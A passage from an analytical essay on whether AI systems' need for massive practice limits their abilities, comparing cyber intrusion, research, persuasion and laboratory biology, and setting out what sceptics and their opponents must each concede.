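The first row fits the argument from simulators well. Intrusion is the dangerous skill that most resembles a game, and a model's ability there has risen to the top of OpenAI's scale. The second row fits too, in that models do best on the part of research that a program can check. (Long tasks with a single late score remain expensive there. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that one test of research engineering allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task.)

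Persuasion has few of a game's properties, yet AI systems already outperform experts at it in controlled tests. Pre-training probably explains this, because much of persuasion consists of producing text, and the internet holds an enormous amount of argument, advice and salesmanship. Reed's exception for programming therefore seems to extend further than he suggests. A model can learn a skill without a simulator if the written record contains the work itself. The properties in the table help predict where mass practice can push a skill beyond the human record, but not how good a model is before that practice starts.

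Laboratory biology has neither advantage in full. Models can learn what to do from written protocols, and they give useful advice. Practical work, such as noticing that a sample looks wrong and fixing it, leaves few records and can go only as fast as the living material allows. The system card's assessment covers help to people who would still have to do the work by hand, so it is not evidence that the model itself has laboratory skill.

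### What each side has to give up

Where a simulated environment is cheap to copy and a program can score the result, a system's need for a lot of practice has mostly raised the cost of training rather than limited what the system can eventually do. Sceptics are right that practice on one fixed task produces little general ability, as AlphaZero showed, but practice on a wide enough range of tasks can produce systems that learn new ones quickly. After the Adaptive Agent and ARC-AGI-3, the open question is how wide that range has to be and how far beyond it the ability extends.

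The sceptic can still make a narrower claim that is harder to refute. Nobody has shown a system that joins an unfamiliar organisation, learns from a few dozen serious mistakes over several months and ends up as good as a capable new employee. Self-play can also leave weaknesses that no amount of further self-play exposes, as the attacks on Go programs showed, and an untested system may have such weaknesses in places that matter. A sceptic who relies on this claim has to say which risks depend on learning on the job from so few mistakes, since breaking into computers at scale may not.

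People who reject the sceptic's conclusion still have to accept three limits. First, experience is easy to generate only in some settings. Someone has to build the simulator and define the score, and both can be wrong. Second, computation replaces samples only to the extent that the learner has an accurate model, which is why EfficientZero V2 excelled at some Atari games but made almost no progress in Private Eye. Third, running millions of copies of one policy doesn't solve slow adaptation. Copies that meet a new situation at the same moment are all equally inexperienced with it, and they can pool what they learn only as fast as the results come in.

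That limit is severe in work tied to physical processes. If an experiment takes five days, a learner gets at most 73 rounds of trial and correction in a year. Extra laboratories would not add rounds, just as extra sandboxes don't for long coding tasks. A learner that needs ten rounds would finish in under two months, while one that needs a thousand would take nearly 14 years.
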